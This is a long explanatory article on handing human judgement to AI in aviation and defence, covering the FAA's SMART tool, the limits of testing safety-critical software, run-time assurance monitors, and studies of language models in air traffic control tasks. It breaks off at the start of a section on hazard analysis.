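# Replacing Human Judgement with AI in Aerospace and Defence

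## What is being handed to AI, and why?

In aerospace and defence, replacing human judgement with AI means having software make assessments or decisions that trained people used to make. These people include pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance inspectors, intelligence analysts and commanders who authorise strikes. Machines have done parts of these jobs for decades. Autopilots hold altitude, for example, and engine computers meter fuel. Newer systems forecast congestion across a continent's airspace, pick out objects in drone video and draft plans in ordinary language. Airlines, air traffic services, manufacturers and armed forces are putting some of these newer systems into daily use.

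Much of the work in these fields is safety-critical, meaning that a failure can kill people or destroy the vehicle or the mission. An air traffic controller who keeps two aircraft apart does safety-critical work. It is less clear whether a planner who decides in the morning which flights should leave ten minutes late does too. That decision alone will not cause a collision, but it affects how many aircraft the controller has to handle at noon.

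### Calculation, judgement and decision support

In a calculation, the inputs and a rule fix the answer, so two competent people with the same inputs get the same result. Judgement is needed when they could reasonably differ, because the evidence is incomplete or because the choice means giving up one benefit for another. When a thunderstorm is moving towards an airport, working out from the schedule how many aircraft will arrive in each quarter of an hour is calculation. It takes judgement to decide whether to hold twenty of them on the ground, which will certainly delay them, or let them take off in the hope that the storm turns aside.

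The line is less clear inside software. A program that ranks routes needs a formula for what makes a route good, and whoever writes that formula decides how to weigh fuel against delay and one operator against another. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control. AVweb's *SMART Could Improve Business Aviation Access, Bedford Says* reports that at a business aviation convention in October 2026, an official of the host association asked FAA head Bryan Bedford whether the agency's new planning software would accommodate on-demand flights or mainly benefit the scheduled airlines. The software's ranking will reflect an answer to that question, but arithmetic cannot provide one.

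Older automation follows rules that engineers wrote. Predictive machine learning derives its rule from past data and produces a score, a class or a forecast. Generative AI, chiefly large language models, produces text, code, images or plans. These differences matter most when checking the output. A forecast of forty arrivals between four and five o'clock can be compared with the actual count at five. A generated plan has no single right answer to compare it with, and it can read well even when it relies on an invented fact. An autopilot's good safety record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a language model.

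Any of these technologies can be part of a decision support system, software that recommends an option for a person to accept or reject. The term describes the person's formal power, not how much they use it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers describe human control by the person's position relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person *in* the loop, the system acts only after that person approves the action. Examples are a traffic manager who must accept a proposed reroute before it takes effect, and an officer who must approve each target that software such as the Pentagon's Maven system proposes.

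A person *on* the loop watches the system act and can step in. Airline pilots are on the loop during an automatic landing in fog, when they monitor the approach and are ready to break it off. The crew of a Patriot air-defence battery are on the loop in automatic mode, when the battery fires at incoming missiles unless they stop it.

When people are *out* of the loop, they have no part once the system is running. If the pilot of a small aircraft collapses and nobody else aboard can fly, a passenger can press a button to start Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that chooses an airport, radios its plans and lands. A military example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters. Its operators choose the area, but nobody approves the particular radar it attacks after launch.

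### Three kinds of substitution

Automation can let an employer cut a post. Airliners once carried a flight engineer, but 1980s designs automated enough systems monitoring for airlines to fly with two pilots. The second pilot is the obvious next candidate. At his confirmation hearing in June 2025, Bedford told senators that some European officials had considered single-pilot flying with AI-like assistance, but that the FAA was "a long ways away" from it, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Nominee Pledges Safety Culture Overhaul, No Privatization Yet*.

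An employer can also automate a task and keep the person. Not every new machine automates a judgement. The FAA has moved 17 control towers from paper flight strips to electronic ones, according to CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, but controllers using the electronic strips still make the same decisions. Software that compares thousands of possible routes and ranks one first takes over some of the judgement involved in choosing a route.

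A person can also keep the job and, nominally, the task, but sign without judging. Staffing tables show cut posts and manuals show automated tasks, but nothing records this change, because the procedure, job title and approval box stay the same. It is also the only one of these changes that can happen without anyone choosing it.

### The FAA's SMART programme

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is the largest current test of these distinctions in civil aviation. The FAA began limited operations with it on 21 September 2026 at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, the three big airports around Washington, D.C. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, developed SMART. Alaska Airlines and other carriers were already using the company's similar product for airline dispatchers.

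The $875 million contract runs for twelve years and covers more than the software overhaul, as AVweb noted in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, although WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) gave that sum as the price of the overhaul. The Transportation Department chose the company in June to supply both SMART and a new data system for the FAA's national command center, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*.

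SMART combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, flight paths, airport capacity and controller staffing, to forecast where demand will exceed capacity. It then recommends changes to routes and departure times. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told CBS News that the software might, for example, show a conflict 45 days ahead, which planners could clear by moving some flights five, seven or ten minutes. SMART uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI, as Davis explained in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*. Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

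The software advises the traffic managers who balance the flow of flights across the whole airspace, not the controllers who keep individual aircraft apart. According to AVweb, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the output and forward recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. Phillip Buckendorf, the developer's chief executive, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the machine does the computation and the human operator is "the decider".

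The government has said plainly that AI will not replace air traffic controllers. Duffy told CBS News "hell no" in April when asked whether he would replace a controller and have AI manage the airspace. At the launch, the FAA said that SMART "cannot be used to replace" the role of controllers or to take over an aircraft. Dave Riley, a retired controller who doubts that the software will do as much as its promoters promise, likewise told WVIA that it would be another tool and would not replace humans.

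Officials have been less consistent about whether SMART affects safety. One project participant said in May that it was not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, 2026). FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* described it as a tool for cutting delays, not for improving safety. Yet the FAA wrote in its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft safely separated and that SMART "helps them do that". Both descriptions can be true if SMART affects safety only through the controller's workload, though a bad recommendation could also increase that workload.

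The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said that it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not comment on the effect on its members. In the fuller statement carried by Common Dreams in *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*, the union added that new technology should complement controllers' professional judgement and not replace it.

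Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat whose district includes Reagan National, called on launch day for the FAA to suspend SMART. He objected to the use of his constituents as "guinea pigs". He said he had learned that controllers had received no training on the system before its adoption and had heard that it could adjust schedules and potentially routes. He complained more broadly that the government was using AI instead of rebuilding the controller workforce. Duffy called this "complete stupidity" on Fox News, arguing that better weather prediction leads to better decisions.

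Beyer then spoke to Bedford, and by 2 October he was describing "a good conversation" that had eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). But a week later he helped lead a letter, published by Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026), that asked the FAA to pause SMART. The signatories said they had seen no safety evaluation, and that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the rollout days beforehand or not at all. They also noted that White House guidance classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing, independent review and operator training, and asked whether the department had applied that label to SMART.

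On 10 November the FAA instead extended SMART to all 22 centers that handle en route traffic, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Davis reported that officials said the expansion followed phased testing and employee training. On 13 November a telecommunications failure stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause, saying the platform feeds nothing directly into the air traffic control system. On 24 November two dozen House Democrats asked for the data behind the expansion and cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns.

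At a House hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines, that it had expanded the tool because aviation stakeholders wanted to try it on other routes, and that a safety officer was working within the project (MeriTalk, *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*). Representative Hank Johnson pressed him for the benchmarks that would show readiness to expand, but Bedford named none. Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, said that if SMART left controllers' procedures unchanged, the labour groups should be confirming it, but they were saying the opposite.

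### How approval can become a formality

SMART's rules keep a person in the loop at several points, but those people could gradually stop exercising judgement even if the rules stayed the same.

In its first 50 days the software helped to reroute 180 flights, fewer than four a day, which is few enough for a specialist to consider each proposal carefully. The FAA handles roughly 45,000 flights on a typical day. Suppose, for illustration, that the nationwide version proposed a change to one flight in twenty. The national desk would then receive about 2,250 proposals a day, or one every 38 seconds around the clock. Reviewers would reasonably study the unusual cases and approve the rest. If the rest turned out well, they would have good reason to study fewer. Supervisors would get used to the pace and staff shifts accordingly, and a reviewer who insisted on working through each case would soon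 delay traffic.

The layers of review may catch fewer errors than expected. A local manager receives a proposal that specialists in Washington and Warrenton have already passed, and may reasonably assume that they did the hard checking. The specialists may have assumed that the local manager, who knows the airspace, would do it. Reviewers may also lack independent information to check a proposal against. SMART's selling point is that it merges more data than a person can, so the display they consult comes largely from the system under review. The lawmakers raised automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and noted that overwork makes it worse.

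None of this shows that it has happened at the FAA. Finding out would take the kind of records the October letter requested, showing how much weight staff must give a recommendation, whether they can override it after local leadership has accepted it, and whether anyone logs the overrides. Even with a full log, if reviewers accept 99 recommendations in 100, that could mean the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking them. To tell which, an auditor has to know what reviewers did with the recommendations that were wrong.

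### The case for substitution

The argument for handing judgement to AI begins with the mistakes people make now. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National and killed 67 people. Common Dreams summarised the federal investigators' finding as a chain of human errors. A runway collision at LaGuardia in March 2026 killed two more. "As human beings, we can make mistakes", Duffy told CBS News the following month, explaining why he wanted new tools. Some of the errors were institutional. Investigators said the FAA should have acted on 85 near misses recorded before the Washington collision. Software that searches such records for patterns would take over a judgement that the FAA failed to make.

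Some of the work suits people badly, however well they train. Watching a screen for a rare event is the classic example. In the 1940s, after radar operators on long patrols had missed submarines, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth found that watchers detected fewer signals after the first half hour. Pilots can also lose consciousness in a hard turn, which leaves them unable to make any decision. The US Air Force fits F-16s with a system that flies the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot has not reacted.

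The strongest military argument is speed. A sea-skimming missile at 300 metres a second covers its last five kilometres in about 17 seconds. A ship's crew may not have time to detect it, agree on what it is and approve each shot. Jamming is another reason, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive an operator's permission. Civil traffic management allows more time, but it can also fall behind events. Bedford told the House that 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert because a storm moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. He said that SMART's predictions could have helped planners to route around it. This is plausible, but he said it after the event, and his agency had bought the software.

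The FAA is also short of controllers. It had about 11,000 certified controllers in April 2026, roughly 12 per cent below its target of 12,563, according to Washington Post figures relayed by Common Dreams. WVIA put the shortfall in the thousands and described mandatory overtime and gruelling schedules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that hiring and certification had not kept up with the growth of air travel, as NPR reported in *'We can do better,' FAA head says of work to update U.S* (2026). A fair comparison is therefore between the software and a tired controller on an overtime shift, rather than an ideal one. If planners can reduce traffic peaks before aircraft leave the gate, that controller has fewer conflicts to resolve.

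SMART does not fill controller vacancies, however. Bedford himself told the October convention that the FAA must keep hiring controllers "at a record pace". Controller staffing is also one of the system's inputs, so the better SMART works, the more smoothly the FAA can schedule flights around a vacancy, and the less urgent that vacancy may look. Beyer's charge of substitution could therefore come true without anyone breaking the promise that AI will not replace controllers.

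In May, Bedford said that optimising schedules to remove the padding airlines add to flight times would save about $1 billion a month in crew, fuel and maintenance costs, according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). The contract costs an average of about $73 million a year. CBS News had reported a possible price of $6 billion to $10 billion for the AI software, but even $10 billion spread over twelve years would be only about 7 per cent of the saving Bedford described over that period.

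Results so far are much smaller. The FAA says SMART saved an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each of those 180 flights. That adds up to 30 hours and at most 14,400 gallons of fuel, which would be worth less than $150,000 even at $10 a gallon. These figures come from a limited trial in one region and leave out crew costs and any knock-on delays that the reroutes prevented. They are also estimates, because nobody can measure how long a flight would have taken on the other route.

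## Why is it hard to show that an AI is safe enough to replace a person?

The FAA estimated how much fuel SMART saves from fifty days of limited operations. A trial of that length would not be enough to show that an AI system is safe in a job where one mistake can destroy an aircraft, because fatal airline accidents are so rare that the trial would almost certainly end without one even if the system were unsafe.

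### The one-in-a-billion target

Regulators limit how often the equipment on a large aeroplane may fail, and the limit is stricter where the consequences are worse. The most serious category is a catastrophic failure condition, which would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which guides manufacturers, each such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour.

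The figure of one in a billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided that rate equally among them.

The target therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the FAA makes clear that it is not a goal for the overall accident rate. Meeting the target is not enough by itself, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. The target covers equipment on board, so it does not apply to ground software such as SMART. Armed forces also set their own limits for military aircraft. But an AI that took over a pilot's work in an airliner would have to meet the target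 wherever an error could bring the aircraft down.

### Why nobody can test to that level

Suppose a system runs for *n* hours without failing. If its true failure rate is a constant λ per hour, the chance of this is e^(−λn). Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn ≈ 3, so the highest rate they cannot rule out is about 3/*n*.

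To lower that upper bound to one in a billion, testers need three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 342,000 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. By the same arithmetic, testers need far fewer hours for less severe failures, such as a hazardous one, which might kill a few people, or a major one, which cuts safety margins or adds significantly to the crew's workload.

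| Severity | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft, non-stop | 1,000 aircraft, non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot show that such software is reliable enough. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait on average 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit on test, and 114 years with 10,000 units.

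They also examined the shortcut of fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improving trend. Using data on six programs from an earlier experiment, they estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Their calculation suggests that testing can be practical for systems that make decisions infrequently. Flight-control software takes in new data ten or more times a second, so it has tens of thousands of chances to fail every hour. For a system that makes one decision a day, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to about 16 months if a computer can run each test case in a tenth of a second. Traffic planning is closer to that pace than flight control is, so fast simulation could help there. But testers must also determine whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli pointed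 out, and that is difficult when a judgement has several defensible answers. The simulator must also present situations in realistic proportions, including those that nobody has encountered yet.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood likewise concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, was more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubted that they could in every case.

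Supporters of substitution can fairly object that no pilot has passed a three-billion-hour test either. Showing that an AI is as safe as a pilot would take less testing. If human crews made a fatal error once in, say, ten million hours, an AI would need 30 million failure-free hours to show that it was no worse. A large fleet could collect those hours in a few years by running the AI in the background while pilots flew. But this would not show how the AI handles situations created by its own earlier decisions.

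Examiners can license a new pilot after watching a few hours of flying because they know a lot about people with similar training. They don't have that knowledge about a new model, and an updated version of a familiar one may fail in situations that the earlier version handled. Learning from experience in service is also dangerous. *Glass cockpits*, which replaced dials with screens, were the last radical change in how crews and machines share work. They at first brought a spate of "automation-assisted accidents", according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025).

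### How conventional software avoids the test, and why a learned model cannot

Conventional avionics software has not passed this test. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and it lets manufacturers offer evidence of disciplined development instead. For software, the usual route is DO-178C, an industry standard that grades its demands from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level D, where the effects are minor. (Level E software has no effect on safety.)

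The method depends on tracing code and tests back to requirements. Engineers start with what the aircraft system must do, derive requirements for the software, break these down into detailed ones and write code to meet each. For example, a warning may be required to sound if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A reviewer can find the lines of code that compare the height with 500 feet and check the gear, as well as the tests at 499 and 501 feet. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) lists some of the objectives such a project must satisfy: the high-level requirements must be accurate, consistent, verifiable and traceable to the system requirements.

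Engineers also trace the code back to the requirements. At the stricter levels, they measure *structural coverage*, a record of which parts of the code the tests have run. If no test has run a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the line should not be there. All this work gives reviewers good reasons to believe that no dangerous fault remains, but it does not prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. Decades of service support the reviewers' belief.

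A neural network has no equivalent of those lines of code. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody can point to the weights that recognise a vehicle on a runway. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing an aviation standard for machine learning, explains that the machine develops the low-level design and engineers cannot trace that design directly to the system's purpose. Structural coverage is also uninformative, because almost any input exercises the whole network. A handful of test images can produce complete coverage without showing how the network will handle the next image.

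*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) emphasises the problem of non-determinism in neural networks, where the same input may not give the same output. Robert McGivern, a software engineer at the consultancy Beca, points out that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. This repeatability does not solve much, though. After tests of the landing-gear code at 499 and 501 feet, a reviewer can also predict what it will do at 300 feet, because the reviewer can read the rule. But a network that classifies one image correctly may still misclassify another that looks almost identical to the human eye.

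McGivern concludes that manufacturers can certify learned models today only at level D. The committee's draft would extend this to level C, where failures are major but not hazardous. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish the draft in June 2026, but the target on the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, is now 31 December. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is meanwhile moving towards requirements for particular domains. The committee's level C limit fits the arithmetic above, whatever the reasons for it, because major failures are the only ones that a manufacturer could plausibly test for in weeks with a large fleet.

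### Conditions that the tests missed

Failure-free hours are good evidence only if future flights resemble the ones on record. A situation that arises once in a million flight hours has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a million hours of data. A model could handle that situation wrongly every time and still have a perfect record. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists rare weather, unusual equipment faults and incomplete sensor data among the reasons why high accuracy is not enough for certification.

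Engineers deal with this partly by declaring an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which they have shown that a system works. For a camera system that finds runways, these might be daylight, five kilometres of visibility and standard painted markings. The people who write the list may overlook a condition that matters, such as low sun on a wet surface. Something must also detect when the aircraft has left the domain. A network that receives an image unlike anything in its training data will normally still produce an answer, sometimes with a high confidence score. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, but they often realise that something is odd and slow down or ask for help.

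The 3/*n* formula is valid only if dangerous inputs arrive by chance, but in war the enemy chooses the conditions. An enemy who discovers a decoy that fools a target-recognition model will use it as often as possible, so an input that would have come up by accident once in a billion hours can come up on every mission. No peacetime test can include decoys that the enemy will design after studying the system.

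Civil aircraft also receive hostile inputs. Since 2023, transmitters near war zones have fed airliners false GPS positions, and some crews have received "pull up" warnings while cruising far above any terrain. Those crews could check their altitude and disregard the warning. If software had acted on the same false position without a person or an independent check, it could have made a violent and unnecessary manoeuvre.

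### One error across a whole fleet

If 1,000 aircraft meet the same unfamiliar condition, and each human crew has an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging it, about ten crews will get it wrong. If all 1,000 aircraft instead use the same model, and that model has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging the condition, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will misjudge it and a 1 per cent chance that all of them will. The average number of errors is ten in both cases, but air traffic control can deal with ten scattered errors far more easily than with 1,000 at once.

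A second computer is the standard protection against hardware faults, but it gives little protection against a model's errors if it runs the same model. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. In August 2023, Britain's air traffic service received an airline's flight plan that contained two waypoints with the same name, thousands of miles apart. The computer that processed flight plans could not interpret it and shut down. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. Staff entered flight plans by hand while the service restricted traffic, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

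Separately written programs do not fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. When the researchers ran them on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from two AI models trained on overlapping data.

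People also share errors, since pilots learn from the same manuals and can misread the same confusing display. A shared model has the advantage that once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every aircraft, while an airline has to retrain its pilots one at a time. But for faults that nobody has found yet, using the same model everywhere removes the variety that would have limited the damage and helped people notice the problem.

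### The safety barrier that nobody counted

Engineers estimate the risk of a catastrophe by drawing a fault tree, which works back from the accident to the failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of two independent failures if both must occur, and add them if either would be enough.

People are hard to include in these safety calculations because the FAA does not consider it feasible to put a number on crew error. If a manufacturer's analysis relies on the crew to act, it may assume that they succeed, provided specialists agree that the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. If the analysis does not rely on the crew, it may leave them out altogether. Neither approach measures what the crew actually contributes.

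A famous military example is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre in September 1983. The satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Petrov correctly judged that this was a false alarm and reported it as one. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. A reliability analysis of the satellites would not have included his doubts.

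Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of leaving people out of a safety calculation. Suppose that a flight system issues a dangerous command once in a million hours and that a separate monitor misses one in 1,000 of these. Multiplying the two rates gives one accident in a billion hours, which meets the target. This calculation ignores the crew. Suppose that they catch nine in ten of the dangerous commands that the monitor misses. Suppose also that situations no analyst foresaw arise 1,000 times in a billion hours, and that all would be fatal without the crew, who fail to handle only one. The crew's own mistakes, however, cause 100 accidents in the same billion hours.

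| Cause of accident, per billion flight hours | With crew | Crew removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command that the monitor misses | 0.1 | 1 |
| Situation that no analyst foresaw | 1 | 1,000 |
| Crew's own mistake | 100 | 0 |
| **Total** | **101.1** | **1,001** |

Removing the crew makes flying about ten times more dangerous, although the official calculation still gives one accident in a billion hours. But if unforeseen situations arose only ten times in a billion hours, there would be about 100 accidents in that time with the crew and 11 without them, so removing the crew would make flying about nine times safer. An AI that could handle some of the unforeseen situations would further strengthen the case for removing the crew.

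Whether an AI is safe enough to replace a person depends on how often people prevent accidents that nobody planned for, and this is the figure with the poorest records. Investigators study a crew's errors after a crash, but a crew that solves an unusual problem may land on time and file no report.

### Confining the machine

Engineers have a good reply to much of this, which is to stop trying to prove that the complex system is safe and to limit the harm it can do. McGivern, for example, recommends that conventional software oversee a learned model and restrict its authority, perhaps by capping how steeply an autopilot may bank. Run-time assurance develops the idea further. A simple, verified monitor takes control from a complex system when that system is about to leave safe limits. For a drone that must not cross a boundary, it could work like this:

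1. Engineers express the limits as quantities that sensors can measure. The drone must stay inside the boundary, and it cannot fly faster than 20 metres a second.
2. They design a simple backup manoeuvre and verify it. Braking at 4 metres per second squared stops the drone within 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres.
3. The AI flies the drone, while the monitor checks ten times a second whether braking would still work if it waited for one more check. The drone can cover 2 metres between checks, and its measured position may be 10 metres out, so the monitor needs 62 metres in hand.
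4. If the distance to the boundary falls below 62 metres, a switch disconnects the AI and applies the brakes.
5. The AI regains control only when the drone is well clear, so that control does not flick back and forth.

As long as the sensors, switch and brakes work, the drone will not cross the boundary, whatever mistake the AI makes. Engineers therefore have to prove the safety of a monitor and a backup instead of the AI, and both are small enough to check line by line under DO-178C.

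A monitor protects only against dangers that someone wrote down, so the one in the example would let the AI hit a crane inside the boundary. The monitor also needs information that the AI's failure cannot corrupt. The FAA includes sensors that feed several systems in its list of common causes of failure. If the AI and the monitor share a GPS receiver, one false position can make both fail. Engineers must also choose the margin carefully, because users will find a way to turn off a monitor that annoys them by intervening too early.

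### Three automatic functions

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 is the best-known success of this approach. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. It waits until an attentive pilot would have reacted, then rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and hands back control. The late trigger keeps false alarms rare, and the pilot can override the manoeuvre. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his jet dived faster than sound until the system pulled it out. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

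On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after an air traffic controller's instruction conflicted with a correct automatic one. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that exchanges transponder signals between aircraft to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. But the Swiss controller, who was working two positions alone while some of his equipment was down for maintenance, had just told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed him and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended, and all 71 people on board died.

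If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and the Tupolev crew's documents were unclear about which instruction had priority. International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow TCAS in such a conflict. Überlingen is strong evidence against the assumption that a human veto always adds safety. It is weaker evidence for replacing controllers, because TCAS solves one well-defined geometric problem in the last minute before a collision, while the controller's job is to keep aircraft from getting that close.

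The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when people trust a narrow function too much. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings activated MCAS repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise the nose. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

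MCAS was conventional software that met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong, and tracing code to requirements cannot reveal that kind of error. Boeing had also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, although it had left MCAS out of their manuals. It counted the crew as a safeguard but greatly overestimated how reliable they could be amid several simultaneous alarms. Congress has since told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the FAA revised its guidance accordingly in 2024.

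MCAS was itself a protective function, meant to act when the aircraft approached a limit. Any monitor able to take over a flight can cause the same kind of accident if nothing checks its inputs.

### Why generative models are harder to confine

The F-16 system and TCAS work because their designers could define the danger as a distance and a time, and could name a response that is nearly always safe, such as pulling up. Generative models seldom do this kind of work. When a language model summarises a maintenance history or drafts a plan for an air campaign, no sensor measures whether the summary is faithful or the plan is wise. A monitor can check that a number lies between two limits, but no comparable formula can detect that a paragraph leaves out the one relevant fault or includes an invented one.

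A safe fallback is also harder to find. A drone can brake and a jet can climb, but if a system advising a commander under attack is about to give bad advice, switching it off leaves the commander with no advice, and waiting may be as dangerous as acting. Errors can also be harder to detect in time. TCAS can detect a collision course while there is still time to avoid it, but an error in a repair instruction may stay hidden for months before the part fails. Run-time assurance also requires an independent monitor, and using one language model to check another does not provide one, because the two may share training data and miss the same errors.

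Developers can still confine a generative model by turning its output into something that conventional software can check. For example, a language model might propose a diversion for an aircraft with a sick passenger, and ordinary code could then reject any airport that had too short a runway or bad weather, or that the aircraft lacked the fuel to reach. But the code would not reject an airport for being two hours from the nearest suitable hospital unless somebody had thought to write that rule.

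## How good is the judgement of generative models in these jobs?

When ordinary software cannot check a model's answers, safety depends on how often they are right and whether anyone can tell when they are wrong. Researchers have tested large language models on four kinds of aerospace and defence work: talking to pilots, looking for hazards, answering maintenance questions and making decisions in simulated crises. The models usually produce answers in the correct form, but the content is much less reliable. In some tests it changed when researchers asked the same question again.

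### Talking to pilots

Air traffic control looks like a promising job for a language model, because controllers speak in short, standardised phrases. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They transcribed the radio conversation from a real Cessna flight around San Francisco Bay, which contained 36 pilot transmissions with the controllers' replies. They gave each model the pilot's transmissions one at a time and had it reply as the controller.

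A separate model, GPT-5.5, marked a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. The nine models averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns but only 2.1 for operational correctness. GPT-5.4, the best overall, averaged 2.86 for correctness. A human expert who re-marked 180 replies gave about a point more on every criterion, but also marked correctness lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's marks, which probably made the two agree more. GPT-5.5 marked only the replies that most resembled the real controllers', so the scores reflect the models' best replies.

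The researchers wrote five sets of instructions, from a bare description of the role to a long list of rules and examples that a pilot helped refine. Models did worst with the longest set. They tended to answer "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely. In one case, a model that had already answered "Roger" several times did so again when the controller should have ended radar service and passed the flight to Hayward on a new frequency. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controllers' words, it produced the right handover and frequency.

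However, the correct history caused a different error. It included wind and pressure readings that real controllers had given the pilot, so the models began to give readings too, but made up the values. A made-up pressure reading is dangerous because pilots set their altimeters by it. If a pilot enters 29.92 inches of mercury when the true figure is 29.62, the aircraft is about 300 feet lower than the altimeter shows.

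The comparison with real controllers is partly unfair because the controllers had radar, weather reports and a view of other traffic, while the models had only the conversation. A person with only the transcript would also have had to guess. A model connected to live data might do much better, but this experiment did not test one. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models should stay out of the control loop, but see a use for them in drafting routine transmissions, running training simulators and screening recordings.

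Models have done better on tasks with a clearer answer. Ghazanfari and colleagues cite a study of airports without control towers in which models combined radio calls, weather, aircraft tracks and charts to tell normal situations from dangerous ones. The models scored above 0.85 on a measure that reaches 1 only when there are no misses and no false alarms. In *AirTrafficGen* (2025), models wrote traffic scenarios for synthetic airspace. In one test, they had to write scenarios in which no two aircraft interacted. Random scenarios averaged 1.2 to 1.8 interacting pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced none at four of the five scenario lengths and averaged 0.1 at the longest. It was less dependable with heavy traffic, where it succeeded in one published example and failed in another. But a simulator can count the interacting pairs before a trainee sees the scenario, so a failure does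 little harm.

### Looking for hazards

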